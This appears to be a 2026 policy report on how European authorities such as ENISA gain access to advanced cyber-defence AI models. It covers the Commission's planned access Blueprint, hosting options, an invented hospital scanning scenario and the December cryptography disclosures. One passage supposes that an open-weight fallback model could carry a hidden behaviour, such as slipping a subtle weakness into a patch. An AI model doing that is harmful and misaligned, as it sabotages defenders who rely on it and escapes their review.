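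That restriction has published terms and names the countries whose companies it targets. Critics had found both missing in June. However, it applies to data-centre chips and does not settle whether a foreigner who prompts an American model is receiving an export. Mayer Brown's lawyers had suggested in June that BIS could publish a control with technical parameters, so that all developers would know which models concerned the government. By early December, the government was still involved in individual access decisions, since Anthropic reviewed every application for its most permissive cyber tier with US officials.

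## July 2026: the Commission plans a European blueprint for access

On 7 July 2026, a week after the United States lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the European Commission set out how it wanted Europeans to get access to such models in future. Section 2.3 of its Action Plan describes a European Blueprint for structured access, due by the end of the year.

In early December, neither a draft nor a final text of the blueprint was public. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the AI Office briefed the AI Act's Advisory Forum, a group of outside advisers, on the Action Plan on 16 November. ENISA had published its own recommendations on the same day as the plan, but they concern how authorities and defenders should prepare for faster attacks, not how they can obtain a model. The account below therefore relies on the Commission's description of the blueprint.

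### The problem the Commission wants to solve

The European Commission objects that access to the best cyber models depends on "provider-specific and often non-European decisions". It accepts that safety may justify keeping a model from the public. But organisations often cannot find out what criteria a provider applies or how it decides, it says, so public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure may get the models too late.

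This description fit Project Glasswing in April better than the market at the end of the year. OpenAI had published its levels of access by May, and Anthropic published its tiers in October. But published tiers do not determine who gets the next model, or when. Anthropic offered ENISA access in early June, and the two then had to agree on terms for secure use, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. ENISA got Mythos 5 only in September, according to the headline of Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). By then version 5.1 existed but remained closed for the time being, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

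The Commission is inconsistent about how much the Blueprint can achieve. In the plan's list of key actions, the Blueprint's purpose is "to ensure" that European organisations can get these capabilities safely and in time. In the press release, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Commission promises only guidance that will "support" organisations in gaining access. The press release is more accurate, because the Commission cannot ensure access to a company's product by publishing guidance.

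The Commission also has not defined which models the Blueprint covers. The plan refers to "AI with advanced cyber capabilities" but sets no threshold. Mythos 5 would surely count. It is less clear whether the Blueprint would cover an ordinary model that a provider has set to refuse fewer requests, such as the version of GPT-5.5 for verified defenders. If the definition is too wide, a routine software purchase could require a European procedure. The US government keeps its threshold secret, and the Commission could do better by publishing one.

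### What the plan settles and what it leaves open

| Element of the Blueprint | What the Action Plan settles | What the drafters must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Access criteria | Criteria should suit different types of organisation, such as EU institutions, national authorities, critical infrastructure operators, security companies and researchers | The criteria, and who comes first when places are few |
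| Identification | The Blueprint should describe how to identify these organisations | Who certifies them, and for how long |
| Security criteria | Access should not pose "undue risk" | How much risk is undue, and who checks |
| Faster access | There should be a mechanism to "streamline" access for eligible organisations | Deadlines, the form of application, and whether a provider explains a refusal |
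| Early notice | The mechanism should make it easier for providers to announce planned programmes | Who receives the notice, and how early |
| Knowledge-sharing | EU organisations with access to the same model should share what they learn | What they share, and whether anyone else benefits |
| Contingency measures | There should be EU-level actions for when a provider or a non-EU authority restricts or withdraws access | The actions, and who starts them |

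The Commission writes that the Blueprint "will" include access criteria, but it uses "should" for everything else in the table, which leaves the drafters free to drop an element that proves too difficult. It names only itself and ENISA as drafters, although member states' authorities know most of the organisations that would apply for access. Section 2.3 mentions member states as possible recipients of access and as partners in paying for it.

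### Who certifies an applicant

If an electricity distributor in Slovenia wants to use an advanced model to search its control software for flaws, someone has to confirm that the distributor is real and that the applicant works there. The provider currently does this using business registers and photo identification.

A national authority could do it more easily. The NIS2 directive already requires each member state to keep a list of essential and important organisations, and the distributor is probably on Slovenia's. However, the quality of each list depends on how well the country has applied the directive, and the Commission was still urging member states to finish applying it "as a matter of urgency". Being listed also shows only that an organisation is important, not that it can handle a dangerous tool. Independent security researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source libraries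 would usually not be on any list.

If 27 national authorities certify applicants, the system is only as strict as the least careful of them, because a criminal's front company needs approval from only one. ENISA could apply a single standard, but it does not supervise power companies and would have to rely on information from national authorities. The most workable arrangement is probably for ENISA to decide which facts must be confirmed and for the national authority to confirm them. The provider would still make the final decision on access.

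The drafters also have to decide what makes an organisation European. A Dublin subsidiary of an American cloud company runs systems that many European hospitals depend on, but it may already have access through its parent. The Commission's examples do not include makers of ordinary business software, although the list is not exhaustive. Leaving them out would be a mistake, for the same reason that Anthropic put such companies first.

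### Refusals and scarce places

Section 2.3 contains nothing about refusals, which is odd given the Commission's complaint about opaque decisions. A distributor refused for lack of a security certificate could get one and apply again, but if it isn't told the reason, it has to guess what to fix.

Providers that sign the Code of Practice agree to publish the standards by which they choose certain independent evaluators, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Blueprint could recommend the same for defenders. Providers have some reason to be vague about individual refusals, because a front company could use a detailed explanation to fix the weak parts of its story. Where US officials take part in the review, as they do for Anthropic's most permissive tier, the provider may not be free to explain. A reasonable compromise would be to name the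 type of reason, such as doubts about identity, weak security, lack of capacity or a government's objection.

The Commission also does not indicate how to rank applicants when a provider has more good candidates than places, as already happened when Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June. Press reports named organisations from seven member states and none from the other 20.

If a provider offers ten places to European power companies, it cannot give one to each member state. Ranking companies by number of customers would favour France and Germany. Ranking them by the cross-border damage a failure would cause might favour a small country whose grid connects several larger ones. The provider might prefer companies with enough engineers to fix the flaws the model finds, and the results of Project Glasswing support that choice. But this would give access to the companies that were already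 best defended.

National response teams could ease the problem. If Slovenia's team had a place, it could examine software that many Slovenian operators use and share the fixes with them, so the country would not need a place for each company. The Commission lists member state authorities among the possible recipients but does not say whether one recipient may work on behalf of others.

### Security, speed and early notice

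A thief who steals a vetted defender's account gets a model that refuses very little, so the Blueprint needs security criteria for applicants. Anthropic already has its own. If the European criteria are weaker, the provider will apply its own anyway. If they are different but no stronger, applicants will have to prove their security twice. The Blueprint would help most if it defined one set of evidence that every provider, including the strictest, accepted.

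The same applies to the mechanism for faster access. The Commission wants access "without undue delay" but does not specify a number of days. Anthropic aims to answer applicants for its two lower tiers within two weeks, so a month-long European check before the application would delay access further. The check would save time only if organisations could complete it before the model they wanted existed and then use the result with several providers.

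Early notice would make advance checks more useful, because ENISA could have suitable organisations ready when a programme opened. Unlike the American executive order, the plan suggests no notice period, and it does not specify who should receive the notice. Providers may hesitate to tell the AI Office about an unfinished product, because the Office also enforces the AI Act against them. They might speak more freely to ENISA, which has no such power, but the Commission would then need rules on whether ENISA may pass on the information.

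Organisations can more easily agree to share knowledge about method than about unrepaired flaws. A team that has used a model for a month knows how often it reports flaws that do not exist and how much a thorough search costs, and can tell other teams without putting anyone at risk. Two power companies may run the same controller, so the first to find a fault in it should want the second to know. But a shared list of unrepaired faults would be valuable to attackers, and they could steal it from any organisation that receives it. The Commission limits this exchange to organisations that have access to the model in question. This keeps the number of recipients small, but it excludes organisations without access, which could at least use the repairs.

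The Commission expects participants in the planned testing platform to bring their own model access keys and pay their own costs. A company that a provider has refused would therefore not gain access to that provider's model through the platform.

### If a provider or government cuts off access

The contingency measures respond to the June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commission wants the Blueprint to define "the actions to be executed at EU level" if this happens again, whether a company or a foreign government is responsible.

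It does not name any of those actions, and the EU has few that would work quickly. The EU could negotiate with the government concerned or ask a competing provider to serve the organisations that had lost access, but neither would help much if the US government restricted all American providers at once. The Commission and member states could also move urgent work to an open-weight model on European computers. Elsewhere in the plan, they aim to offer computing power for running advanced models for cyber defence at the EU's AI Factories, its publicly supported AI computing centres. The Commission does not connect this offer with the contingency measures, but the offer is the most practical fallback in the plan because no foreign company could switch off a model already running there.

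EU institutions and 27 governments would struggle to agree on a response during an episode as short as the one in June, so they would need to settle beforehand who decides and which organisations get help first. They might also consider a cause of lost access that the Commission leaves out, which is its own power to restrict models on the European market. It has had this power under the AI Act since August, and a defender who relied on a restricted model could lose access to it too.

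### Guidance without new duties

The Action Plan is a Communication, a document that sets out Commission policy without making law. Virkkunen told reporters that no new legislation would accompany it, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. The Blueprint will not be binding either. The Commission calls it a guidance document that "will not introduce new obligations for providers". Providers will not break any rule by ignoring it, and it will not give organisations a right to complain if a provider refuses them access.

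The Commission nevertheless tries to connect the Blueprint to existing law. Article 55(1)(b) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. Providers can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Measure 5.1 of the Code includes "staging the access to the model" among its examples of ways to make a model safer. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists it beside cleaning the training data and making the model's chain of thought transparent. The Commission intends the Blueprint to identify further safety measures of this kind, which providers can add to their own risk management.

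The connection is weaker than it looks, because staged access reduces risk by limiting who can use a model, whereas the Commission wants the Blueprint to help Europeans get access. A provider could stage access to a dangerous model by giving it only to 50 American companies, and nothing in the example that the Commission cites would require it to include European ones.

The Code could give the Blueprint some indirect weight in another way. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art" in managing systemic risk, and may use something less advanced only if it can conclusively rule the risk out. The Commission also describes the access process it wants as "state-of-the-art". If the Blueprint set out a clearly better method of vetting users, and several providers adopted it, the AI Office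 could ask signatories with weaker methods to justify them. But this would put pressure on providers to vet more carefully, which may exclude more European applicants than it admits. Providers can also show that they comply with the AI Act by means other than the Code.

The Commission and member states will "explore" buying access together when organisations need frontier AI promptly for general use. Section 2.3 includes no budget for this. A joint buyer could negotiate for a notice period before withdrawal, reasons for refusals and a fixed number of places for smaller countries. Unlike guidance, a contract would bind the provider to the terms it agreed to, but it would not protect the buyer from another American export restriction.

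### Why a provider might follow it

Demand is the obvious incentive. The Record notes that the EU can use the size of its market, about 450 million people, to pursue its interests. Yet demand did little for European banks in April, because a company that has decided not to sell does not benefit from more customers. Demand has more effect when a competitor is willing to serve the same customers. OpenAI offered its cyber model to EU bodies on 11 May, and Anthropic made its offer to ENISA about three weeks later. Competition may have contributed to Anthropic's offer, but the timing is weak evidence of this because the Commission had also been lobbying the company.

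Concern for their reputation probably influences providers to some extent. Anthropic answered MEPs' questions in July, after criticism of its absence in May. But public pressure seems more effective at getting providers to offer access than at getting them to deliver working access, because a company can repair its reputation with an announcement. Euronews reported on 7 July that ENISA had gained restricted access to Mythos, two months before the agency could use Mythos 5.

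*Simpler vetting* is the strongest of the incentives because it does not depend on a provider wanting to please anyone. A national authority can often confirm that a customer is allowed to test a particular system, which providers cannot do themselves. If the Blueprint produced reliable certificates, a provider could admit a Slovenian distributor with less work and less risk of a mistake. The incentive would fail if the certificates were unreliable, or if the provider remained fully responsible for any harm and so had to repeat every check.

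The last candidate is *regulatory goodwill*. Providers that sign the Code of Practice get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A provider might hope for similar treatment if it follows the Blueprint, but the Commission has not promised any. It should not do so, because the AI Office has to judge whether a model is dangerous and whether its safeguards work, and a provider's generosity to European ministries is irrelevant to both.

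The Commission's power over providers may even discourage them from disclosing their plans. Euronews reports that leading laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have preferred to let the UK's AI Security Institute evaluate their models because it has no regulatory power. The institute also has more experience than its European counterparts, which may be another reason. But a company that is wary of showing a model to a regulator may be equally wary of telling it about plans for the next one.

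### Reactions to the plan

The Record called the Blueprint the plan's most significant measure but noted that the plan has no legal force. Euronews reported that critics saw the plan as a typical EU reflex to produce paperwork. It also judged that the Commission had little to offer beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate with American companies. Le Monde Informatique called the plan timid in its headline, *Le timide plan de l'UE face aux modèles IA spécialisés en cybersécurité*.

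The criticism is fair as a description, but a binding rule would have been hard to design. The EU can set conditions for models that companies sell in Europe, but forcing a company to supply a model it has chosen not to sell there is much harder, and an American provider could not obey a European order if its own government forbade it. New legislation would also have taken years, while the head start from Mythos Preview lasted about seven months. Even without a new law, the Commission could have stated in July that it expected providers to give reasons for refusals and a minimum period of notice, and then reported publicly which providers complied.

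Aura Salla, a Finnish MEP, raised a different objection in the parliamentary debate, arguing that Europe's dependency "is not primarily about AI models" but about the infrastructure they run on. On this view, even a perfect access procedure would leave European defenders using non-European providers' data centres. According to The Record, European providers hold about 15% of Europe's cloud market, down from roughly 29% in 2017.

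The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington policy group, is more hopeful in *European Commission Announces New Action Plan to Confront Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). It suggests that the plan's measures on access, evaluation and testing could reduce Europe's reliance on the United States and China for frontier models. This seems wrong for the Blueprint, which would organise Europe's use of American models and could well increase it.

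The group's main worry is more convincing. If the EU and partners such as the United States each develop their own procedures, laboratories may have to follow several inconsistent ones, and defenders will wait longer for tools they need. For example, a provider might agree with the US government on a first group of trusted partners and keep the model confidential until those partners have access. It could then hardly give the EU early notice of the programme without American consent. Separate national procedures within Europe would add to the burden, which a single Blueprint could at least prevent.

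The Commission cannot easily align its criteria with the American ones, because the White House decided to share the details of its framework only with participating companies. G7 leaders discussed a common scheme for "trusted partners" at their summit in France in June, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy knew of no concrete progress by the time the plan appeared. The Commission intends the Blueprint as a basis for international cooperation, but its listed priorities for talks with individual partner countries include model evaluation, critical infrastructure and the handling of vulnerabilities, and not access to models.

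## June to December 2026: making access work for a government user

Anthropic, an American company, offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing at the end of May, but the agency needed more than three months to get a working account. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. ENISA was the first EU body to go through this process, so its experience is the best available guide to what other European authorities will need.

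### ENISA's route to Mythos 5

Commission officials flew to San Francisco in late May to learn what Anthropic's Mythos model could do and to ask for access to it, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Anthropic told the Commission over the following weekend that ENISA could have access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards. The two sides also had to agree on how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, which cites the Financial Times. This is hard to settle because a provider that monitors for misuse may see the customer's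 code and the flaws in it.

Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* attributes the wait to months of wrangling over the nature and scope of the access and to the American export restriction in June. The restriction can't explain the whole delay, since the Commerce Department lifted it on 30 June and ENISA waited another ten weeks. But it may have delayed access by more than the 18 days it was in force, because Mythos 5 came back only for approved American organisations, and Anthropic was still discussing other partners with the US government in July. It is not publicly known when Washington agreed to foreign users, or how much of the summer was spent on disagreements over the terms of ENISA's access.

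OpenAI was much faster with GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September. ENISA had access within about a week, TNW reported. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because ENISA already had an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). The agency and OpenAI had probably agreed on most of the terms before Astra existed. If so, most of the delay comes from reaching a first agreement with a provider, and access to later models should follow quickly.

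ENISA's experience with Anthropic does not yet support that hope. In September the agency had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1. An insider told Techzine that the UK's AISI did not have it either, so Anthropic was not singling out the EU. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into its highest access tier. That move should have included ENISA, but by early December there was no public sign that the agency had a later version.

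Political pressure may have helped ENISA get access. Thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups had called for it in May. That month, according to IAPP, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would make sure it got Mythos "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August. However, those powers are for supervising providers, while ENISA's access is for defence. The Commission has not said whether the pressure made any difference.

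The delay used up most of the head start. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 only about two months before the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched it in November.

### What a government user needs

A government user first needs the legal right to test a system. A hospital can test its own server, but a national authority needs either a law that allows it to test that server or the hospital's written permission. ENISA mostly advises others, so it needs their consent to test nearly every system that matters. The user's contract with the model provider must define defensive use so that it clearly includes writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. It should also say whether the user may share results with other authorities.

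The provider will want to know who is using the account. Anthropic caps the number of users in its higher tiers, so an agency has to choose who gets access, and it may want people with security clearance. A company cannot repeat the checks behind a government clearance, which is another reason for a national authority to vouch for applicants, contractors as well as staff.

Data protection may be the most restrictive requirement. ENISA's internal AI policy, adopted in April, bans EU classified information from all AI tools (ENISA, 2026). Staff must also keep sensitive information out of them, including most personal data and anything its owner has marked for limited circulation. The only exception is for models that the Commission runs internally. Details of an unpatched flaw in a ministry's software would normally carry such a marking, so under these rules ENISA could not enter them into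 Mythos.

The policy does let staff use AI to test ENISA's own open-source code, and they can request approval for other uses by describing the purpose, the data, the recipients and the risks. ENISA may have approved an exception for Mythos, but it has not published one. Without an exception, ENISA can use Mythos mainly on public code. This is still useful, because most critical systems contain open-source software, but it leaves out the old, privately written programs that worried European banks in the spring.

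The US government has gone further. An American official said that Mythos had found flaws in classified government systems during an authorised test (Constantin, 2026). A European authority would need a different hosting arrangement and different rules to run a similar test.

The government user and the provider have conflicting interests in logs. ENISA's policy is that staff should keep their prompts when the agency will use the results, so that others can trace how staff got those results. The provider also wants records so that it can detect misuse. But a complete record of a security scan lists the government's weak points, and keeping a copy on the provider's servers gives thieves another place to steal it from. As a compromise, the agency could keep the full text while the provider receives only usage totals and automatic alerts. If an alert looked serious, a named official could examine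 the record and answer the provider's questions. Misuse would be harder for the provider to detect, so it would probably ask for stricter vetting in return.

Before the first scan, the agency should also agree on rules for handling the flaws it finds. The software's maker has to know about a flaw to fix it, and other users need a warning. An intelligence service may prefer to keep a flaw secret from the maker so that it can exploit the flaw itself. A licence for defensive use should rule out withholding flaws for this purpose.

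Fixing vulnerabilities still takes longer than finding them, partly because of what ENISA calls an "authority gap". Attacks may take minutes, while the boards that approve system changes take much longer. An agency that gets a powerful model therefore also needs engineers to check patches and a manager who can approve them at night.

Finally, access needs funding. Anthropic gave Glasswing members usage credits, but these run out, and the engineers' time may cost more than the model. ENISA fears that small European manufacturers will go without the new tools because of the cost. A contract should also require the provider to supply new versions within a fixed number of days, and the agency should set aside time to test each one before relying on it.

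### The testing platform

An organisation with access still has to find out whether the model works on systems like its own. The European Commission wants ENISA and the Joint Research Centre to open a secure platform for this by the end of 2026. The platform is meant for operators in finance, energy, health, transport and public administration.

Participants will bring their own access keys and tools, pay their own costs, remain responsible for their methods and follow shared security and confidentiality rules. ENISA is to decide who may take part and to combine the results. The platform will include cyber ranges, which are simulated copies of networks where a model can attack and repair machines without touching real ones. The Commission wants to reuse existing ranges and build new ones only for sectors that have none. Companies can contribute their own ranges and may receive combined results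 in return.

A power company might bring an API key for GPT-6 Astra and have the model look for a way into a simulated substation. Because the substation is not real, the company can use the provider's ordinary API without revealing an actual weakness. However, the provider could learn the layout of the real network from a very faithful simulation. Simplifying the simulation reduces that risk but makes the test less informative about how the model would perform on the real equipment.

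The participants' results may be hard to combine usefully. If one participant gives a model ten hours and good tools, and another gives it one hour and a bare prompt, the difference in their results is weak evidence about the models. ENISA could ask everyone to run one common exercise with the same tools and budget before starting their own tests. It would then have some comparable figures for its advice to the many organisations that will never use the platform.

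### Where the model runs

A government user can reach a model through the provider's API, through a cloud service in Europe, or on an isolated cluster, meaning government computers with no connection to outside networks. It can also run an open-weight model on its own machines.

| Option | Capability | Secrecy | Update delay | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's API | The best version the provider offers that customer | The provider can usually read requests and answers | Little or none | The provider, if necessary on its government's orders |
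| European cloud | Often the same model | Data can stay in Europe, but the cloud operator may be able to read them | Depends on the contract | The provider or the cloud operator, and the government of either |
| Isolated government cluster | The last version delivered | Only the government can read the data | Perhaps a few weeks, plus time for any export licence | Nobody outside, but the provider or its government can withhold the next version |
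| Open-weight model on government machines | About three to ten months behind the best closed models | Only the government can read the data | Depends on when developers publish | Nobody, but the developer may stop publishing |

"European cloud" can mean two arrangements. If an American company runs the model in a Frankfurt data centre, the data stay in Germany, but the US government can still order the company to stop the service. If a European company runs the machines, the provider has to give it the weights, and the US letter of June also required a licence to export weights. Hosting a model in Europe helps with secrecy and data protection law but does little to prevent a shutdown.

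In *Getting frontier access*, Simon Grimm proposes that American companies supply European governments with isolated domestic clusters for national security. The clusters would run the same models that the US government uses. Updates might arrive a couple of weeks late, which Grimm considers far better than using systems a year or more behind. For ordinary public services, Grimm recommends buying from several providers at once.

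Anthropic already supplies the Pentagon with a version of Claude that the company can neither monitor nor shut down, so the arrangement is technically possible. Supplying a foreign government would be harder. The provider would have to trust it to guard the weights, because anyone who stole them could run the model without any of the provider's controls. The government would also have to buy specialised chips and staff a secure site. Several small countries might have to share a site, and they would then need to agree on who may see each country's flaws.

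Grimm compares the idea to Trident, the missile system that Britain controls but needs American help to maintain. The comparison is useful, but a cyber model loses its value much faster than a missile. Mythos Preview's head start lasted about seven months, so a government that stopped receiving updates would soon have nothing better than an open-weight model. An isolated cluster would easily have preserved a European agency's access during the June restriction, but it would not protect the agency from a year-long dispute.

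Grimm wants national AI security institutes, such as the one Germany announced on 8 June, to negotiate this access. They know the companies and, ideally, have staff who understand the models. But an institute that also evaluates models would be asking a company for access while judging its product. Separate teams with separate managers would reduce this conflict of interest.

### An illustration: a national team scans a hospital system

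The team, the hospital and the flaw in this example are invented. The access rules are the ones that Anthropic had published by December.

A national cyber-incident team wants to check the software a regional hospital uses for patient records. It first has to decide which level of access to request. Anthropic's lowest tier covers checking whether a flaw is real, but writing exploits requires Red Team Access. The team applies for Red Team Access because the hospital's managers will not take the system offline for repairs unless someone proves that a flaw is dangerous. It sends a similar application to OpenAI so one refusal does not end the project.

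Anthropic accepts the team's identity documents and certificates but wants confirmation that the hospital has authorised the test. National law allows the team to advise hospitals but not to break into their computers, so the hospital's director signs a letter authorising the test and listing the servers, dates and permitted methods. If Anthropic had refused access to the higher tier, the team would have used the lower one to find flaws and had its own experts write the exploits.

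The team must now decide what to show the model. It builds a copy of the system on a separate machine, with invented patient records and new passwords. It also asks the software's maker for permission to upload the source code, since the code is commercial property, and the maker agrees. If the maker had refused, the team could have tested the running program without the code or asked the maker to run the scan itself.

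The model flags 40 possible flaws as high or critical. In Anthropic's figures for open-source software, people confirmed about 91% of such reports as real and 62% as both real and high or critical. At those rates, about 36 of the 40 would be real, and about 25 would be real and that serious. The team first checks those an outsider could reach, and confirms that anyone on the hospital's guest network can read patient records without a password.

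The team tells the hospital within the hour, so that technicians can cut the guest network off from the records system. It gives the maker the full technical details. It sends other hospitals with the same software instructions for blocking the route, but withholds the exploit. It also gives ENISA the product's name so that teams in other countries can warn their hospitals. The country's intelligence service asks the team to keep the flaw secret. The team refuses, because its rules and its licence require it to report flaws for repair.

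Ten days later the maker sends a patch, and the same morning a US government order cuts off foreign users of Anthropic's model. The team tries its OpenAI account, but the order covers that too. The team then switches to an open-weight model that it installed and tested months earlier on a computer in its own building.

The team doesn't need a model to check whether the patch stops the known attack, because it kept its own records and can run the exploit again. It does need a model to look for variations that the patch might have missed. The team uses the open-weight model and finds one, the maker corrects the patch, and the hospital installs it four days later than planned. The rest of the 40 reports take longer because the team has to check more of them by hand.

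The team would have lost the exploit along with the account if it had left its records with the provider. It would also have spent the first week installing software if it had waited until the shutdown to choose an open-weight model.

### Planning for lost access, alone and together

The team's fallback model was Chinese, like the strongest open-weight models of late 2026. Running it offline keeps the hospital's data from reaching China, but the model could still have a hidden behaviour, such as adding a subtle weakness to a patch, that current methods cannot reliably detect. A person therefore has to review every patch, which ENISA's policy already requires for any AI-generated code for the agency.

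A weaker model may also be good enough for skilled users. ENISA expects experts using existing models to get results comparable to those of the frontier models. Its source is AISLE, a company that builds a system for finding vulnerabilities, but CERT-EU reports that this system found all 12 vulnerabilities in the coordinated January 2026 disclosure for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The disclosure came three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

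Many hospitals and town councils have neither experts nor suitable computers, so the state or the EU has to provide their fallback. The European Commission says it "will aim to" offer computing power at the AI Factories for running advanced models in cyber defence, but this is the only key action in its plan without a date. Member states can also use the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of vetted private security companies, for vulnerability scans. A practical contingency plan would name the open-weight model to use, reserve machines for it and include a yearly exercise in which participants lose their accounts with American providers without warning.

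Joint purchasing could improve the terms of access before problems arise, but the Commission and the member states have promised only to explore it. With one contract for all 27 countries, small countries would not have to negotiate alone, and the three months it took ENISA suggest how much work that would save. The contract could also require the provider to deliver new versions promptly and to let customers export their records before an account closes.

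European governments have less buying power than their size suggests. Grimm estimates that $3 billion a year, paid to a provider by three large governments together, would equal about 6% of Anthropic's annual revenue. That would get a company's attention but would not let the governments dictate terms. Money was also not the main obstacle to getting access to Mythos.

ENISA suggests that European authorities could instead use their security data as leverage in procurement negotiations. They hold incident reports, malware samples and other data that would be valuable for training defensive models. ENISA attaches conditions, including anonymisation and a clear legal basis. Even so, Europe would be trading information about its own weaknesses for access. It seems reasonable to trade old malware samples, but not recent incident reports from hospitals.

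### Guaranteed access or European models

Contracts and fallbacks reduce the harm from a shutdown, but Europe would still depend on models made elsewhere. European policy experts disagree about whether to make that dependence safer or end it.

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial for Europe. It considers both foreign and European models but focuses on access to foreign ones, because a successful European frontier project would be extremely expensive. A group of experts wrote it between May and September, in a personal capacity and without funding from companies, governments or EU institutions. People from industry could comment on drafts but had no vote.

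Grimm reaches a similar conclusion and opposes rules that would make governments buy European AI. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, has argued for such rules. Grimm gives the example of Mistral's Medium 3.5, which performs worse than OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano and costs 14 times as much. Grimm's objection is convincing for cyber defence, since attackers will not limit themselves to European models.

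The European Commission wants Europe to build its own frontier models as well. It has given a consortium called EUROPA computing time to develop an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages, and it is working with France and Germany on a research effort. It estimates that frontier AI will need hundreds of billions of euros, mostly from private investors, but argues that the cost of not building it may be even larger and will grow every year.

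A contract with Anthropic or OpenAI cannot guarantee access against an order from Washington. The US government could give Europe a formal promise, but it could also withdraw it. Only a copy of the model on European machines would remain available if the US government changed its mind, and that would cover only the version already delivered. The experts' strategy is right about cost, but it may therefore promise more security than any agreement could provide.

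To be a useful fallback, a European model would only have to be better than the open-weight models anyone can download, or similar in ability and easier to trust. Mistral and its competitors have not reached that point in cyber defence, and more public money will not get them there by next year. For 2027, a European authority's best choice is access to American models, backed up by an open-weight model it has already tested. The argument for European models is stronger over ten years, because a long American restriction on access is more likely to occur at least once in that time.

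### What early notice would have meant in December

In its July plan, the Commission asked for early information about providers' planned access programmes. Information about AI companies' discoveries later turned out to matter more. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption that should resist even quantum computers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *On Time Machines and Law* (2026) recounts the NSA's unexpected reason, which was that AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affect some of the cryptography now in use.

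Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs. Each company said it had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models, had reported them promptly to the US government and had consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new American post-quantum standards.

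The joint statement mentions no other government, though The Record reported that the United States briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. The European Commission responded on 3 December that it shared the NSA's concerns and wanted quick adoption of the Quantum Act, a proposed EU law. *Κομισιόν* (Gaveas, 2026) reports that the Commission kept its 2030 target for protecting critical infrastructure. *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026) reports that German authorities did not rule out shorter deadlines. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and European power grids and hospitals could finish about three years later.

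The Blueprint's early notice would not have helped, at least as the Commission describes it. The models were unreleased, so there may have been no access programme to announce. European defenders could not have used the same models to look for the weaknesses. To cover such a case, the Blueprint would have to ask providers to share serious discoveries as well as their plans for new products.

A few weeks' warning would have let European authorities prepare advice, find specialists and stop signing contracts for equipment that uses the affected encryption methods. That is too short for a hospital to replace its encryption, which can take years. For these preparations, the authorities needed to know which algorithms were weak and how urgent the problem was, but not how the attack works, which is the most dangerous part.

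There are good reasons to tell few people. Each new recipient is another possible leak, and telling 27 governments would add many. Attackers might guess which algorithm is weak by watching what the authorities replace first. The American agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat, so they could reasonably put secrecy ahead of speed.

But Europeans have reason to worry about who learns of a weakness first. The NSA protects American systems and spies on foreign ones, and Grimm writes that it uses Mythos for cyberattacks. A government that learns of a weakness before its allies do can repair its own systems while it reads their messages. There is no evidence that the United States did this with the December findings, but European experts fear becoming dependent on American intelligence for such knowledge, according to UNN's *Европу беспокоит возможный контроль США над шифрованием из-за ИИ*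 (2026), which summarises a Politico report.

A small European contact group could meet most of these concerns. Providers would tell a few cleared cryptographers, from ENISA and the strongest national agencies, which algorithms are affected and how quickly to replace them. The cryptographers would advise the other governments without revealing the details. The Commission could propose this in the Blueprint, but it would also have to raise it with Washington, because the companies consulted the US government before telling anyone else.

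## August to December 2026: the Commission's powers to inspect models

Unlike the Blueprint, which providers will be free to ignore, the AI Act is binding. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, order changes and impose fines. These powers apply wherever a provider has its headquarters, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, so they cover OpenAI and Anthropic. By 6 December the Commission had publicly used only its power to ask for information.

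### What providers owe without being asked

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development, the placing on the market, or the use" (RGPD, *Article 55*). They must report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

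The Code of Practice turns these duties into detailed commitments. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not. Companies that have not signed can expect more questions from the Commission.

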